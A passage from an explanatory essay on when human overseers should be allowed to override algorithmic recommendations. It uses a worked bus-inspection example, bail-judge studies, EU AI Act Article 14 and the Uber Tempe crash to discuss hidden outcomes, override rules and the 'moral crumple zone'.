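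The log could also give inspectors a record of how well they work with the aid, which drivers rarely get. But a useful record takes a long time to build up, because ten overrides are too few to judge an inspector's skill by, just as a few simulated emergencies are too few to judge a driver's. Angelova and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but generally couldn't reliably identify them.

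### Outcomes that nobody sees

The four-cell table assumed that the company knew the condition of every bus. In practice, a mechanic examines only the buses that stay behind. Suppose the first depot's 1,000 decisions break down as follows:

| System's advice | Inspector's decision | Sound buses | Faulty buses | Does the company find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 25 | 70 | Yes |
| Hold | Send out | 50 | 5 | No |
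| Send out | Hold | 35 | 10 | Yes |
| Send out | Send out | 790 | 15 | No |

The company finds out about only 140 buses. Inspectors overrode the system on 45 of these and were right about ten, so their overrides appear to be correct 22% of the time. The true figure is 60%. The company misses most of the correct overrides because they put sound buses back on the road, where nobody checked them.

This can reverse the company's decision about oversight. Removing the override would raise errors across all 1,000 buses from 80 to 100. But among the 140 buses, the inspectors made 60 errors and the system alone would have made 35, so a manager who looked only at those buses would conclude that the company should remove the override.

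A bus company can correct the bias by examining some of the buses it sends out. It could check all 55 that the inspectors released against the system's advice and a random tenth of the other 805, counting each bus in the random sample ten times. The estimate would be rough, because there is about a one-in-five chance that the random sample would include none of the 15 faulty buses. The company would therefore need to combine several months of results.

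Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random, so researchers can't find out whether the people judges detained would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. Depending on how well or badly researchers assume these people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them. Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-risk group see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see misconduct in 18%. The researchers repeated this estimate for different risk scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each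 judge's release rate. The method needs enough lenient judges for the trend to be reliable.

An overseer's action can also hide what would have happened without it. When a driver brakes after a collision warning and nothing happens, the log can't show whether the warning was false or the braking prevented a crash. If a reviewer can't tell from video or sensor data either, the organisation should leave the case out of the four cells and report the number of such cases. Counting them all as false alarms would make the aid look worse than it is.

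### Changing when people override

An organisation that finds too many bad overrides has several options short of banning all overrides. To compare these options for the first depot, suppose that sending out one faulty bus does as much harm as needlessly holding 50 sound ones.

| Arrangement | Faulty buses sent out | Sound buses held | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 25 | 75 | 1,325 |
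| Inspectors may override freely | 20 | 60 | 1,060 |
| Inspectors may hold a bus but not release one against advice | 15 | 110 | 860 |
| A second inspector must independently agree to a release against advice | 16 | 70 | 870 |
| The same, but the second inspector mostly goes along with the first | 19 | 70 | 1,020 |

The last two rows assume that the second inspector approves 80% of correct releases. An inspector who judges independently approves 20% of wrong releases, while one who mostly goes along with a colleague approves 80% of them.

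Letting inspectors overrule the advice only to keep a bus in for repair does the least harm, although it produces 125 errors, compared with 80 when they can also release buses against advice. Of the 55 buses they release this way, 50 are sound, which avoids 50 needless repairs, but the five faulty ones do as much harm as 250 needless repairs. The releases would be worthwhile only if a faulty bus on the road were less than ten times as bad as a sound one in the depot. Allegheny County has a similar rule, where screeners can investigate a family whatever its score but need approval to reject a flagged case.

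Adding a second reviewer achieves almost the same result at this depot but requires 55 extra inspections. It also gets 40 more sound buses on the road, which would make it the better choice if the company valued those buses slightly more. Most of the benefit disappears if the second reviewer defers to the first. The AI Act addresses this problem for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

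An organisation could also change what happens by default. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that people may treat a recommendation as the default action as well as a piece of information, so that departing from it has a downside. For example, a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. Albright studied bail judges who got algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's risk predictions hadn't.

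A default can therefore change behaviour without giving anyone new information, but for that reason it may discourage good overrides as much as bad ones. If a stronger default halved every kind of override at the bus depot, total harm would rise from 1,060 to about 1,190. At the second depot, where inspectors override at random, the same change would reduce errors.

Requiring written reasons has a similar effect if it just makes overriding a recommendation more trouble than following it. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that researchers still need to test. The company could make the burden fairer by also asking inspectors to justify a random sample of the recommendations they followed. This would give them a reason to examine the brakes whichever way they decide, and avoid the unequal penalties that can make a sensible person ignore good advice or follow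 bad advice.

Holding people accountable for their decisions doesn't necessarily improve those decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they seldom hear about one who was detained needlessly. When people are scrutinised for only one kind of error, they may just make more of the other kind.

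### Removing the override

An override should go if it does more harm than good and the organisation can't fix it by more limited means. In symbols, the organisation should keep it only if

(correct overrides × harm each prevents) > (wrong overrides × harm each causes)

The second depot fails this test if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Most of the bail judges seem to fail it too, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct. They don't recommend one rule for all judges, because strict rules would also stop the best ones from improving on the algorithm.

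But a log from normal operation can't show how useful an overseer would be when the system breaks. If Allegheny County had removed its screeners' discretion because of one good year, nobody could have overridden the faulty scores. An organisation can reduce this risk by separating two powers that Article 14 lists together. It could stop staff from reversing individual decisions but still let them halt the whole system. Someone would then need to look for signs of a fault, such as a record that suddenly reads zero for thousands of families. Software can do much of this work, which is different from reviewing cases one at a time.

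In the EU, organisations might not be free to make this choice for high-risk systems. Once Article 14 applies, those systems must let overseers disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A deployer could still discourage overrides that are harmful according to its own records, or require a second opinion, but a complete ban would be hard to reconcile with the text. The law could then preserve a power that makes decisions worse. Lawmakers may accept this because they want a person to be able to correct an injustice, but they should know how much worse the decisions are.

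### The moral crumple zone

Overseers also affect who gets blamed when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

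In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel had been watching a television programme on a phone. American accident investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

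The operator had some control and used it badly, so the operator deserves some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that nearly always works for hours, a task people are known to do poorly. Some drivers on the Swedish test track failed at it even though they kept their eyes on the road.

Green argues that oversight policies encourage this shift of blame, because an agency can point to the employee who approved the decision. That weakens the agency's incentive to fix the algorithm and gives the employee a reason to avoid blame even when doing so leads to more errors.

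Blame can also shift from the overseer to the system. Albright suggests that judges followed lenient recommendations partly because they could share responsibility for the decision with the algorithm, and so would face less blame for a mistake. An overseer who can always say "the system recommended it" has little reason to look for the system's errors.

An organisation can avoid both problems by holding overseers responsible only for what they could have done with the time, information and authority they had. Suppose the bus company asks one inspector to clear 200 buses in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If the inspector misses a worn brake pad, the company should change the schedule, because disciplining the inspector won't give the next one any more time.
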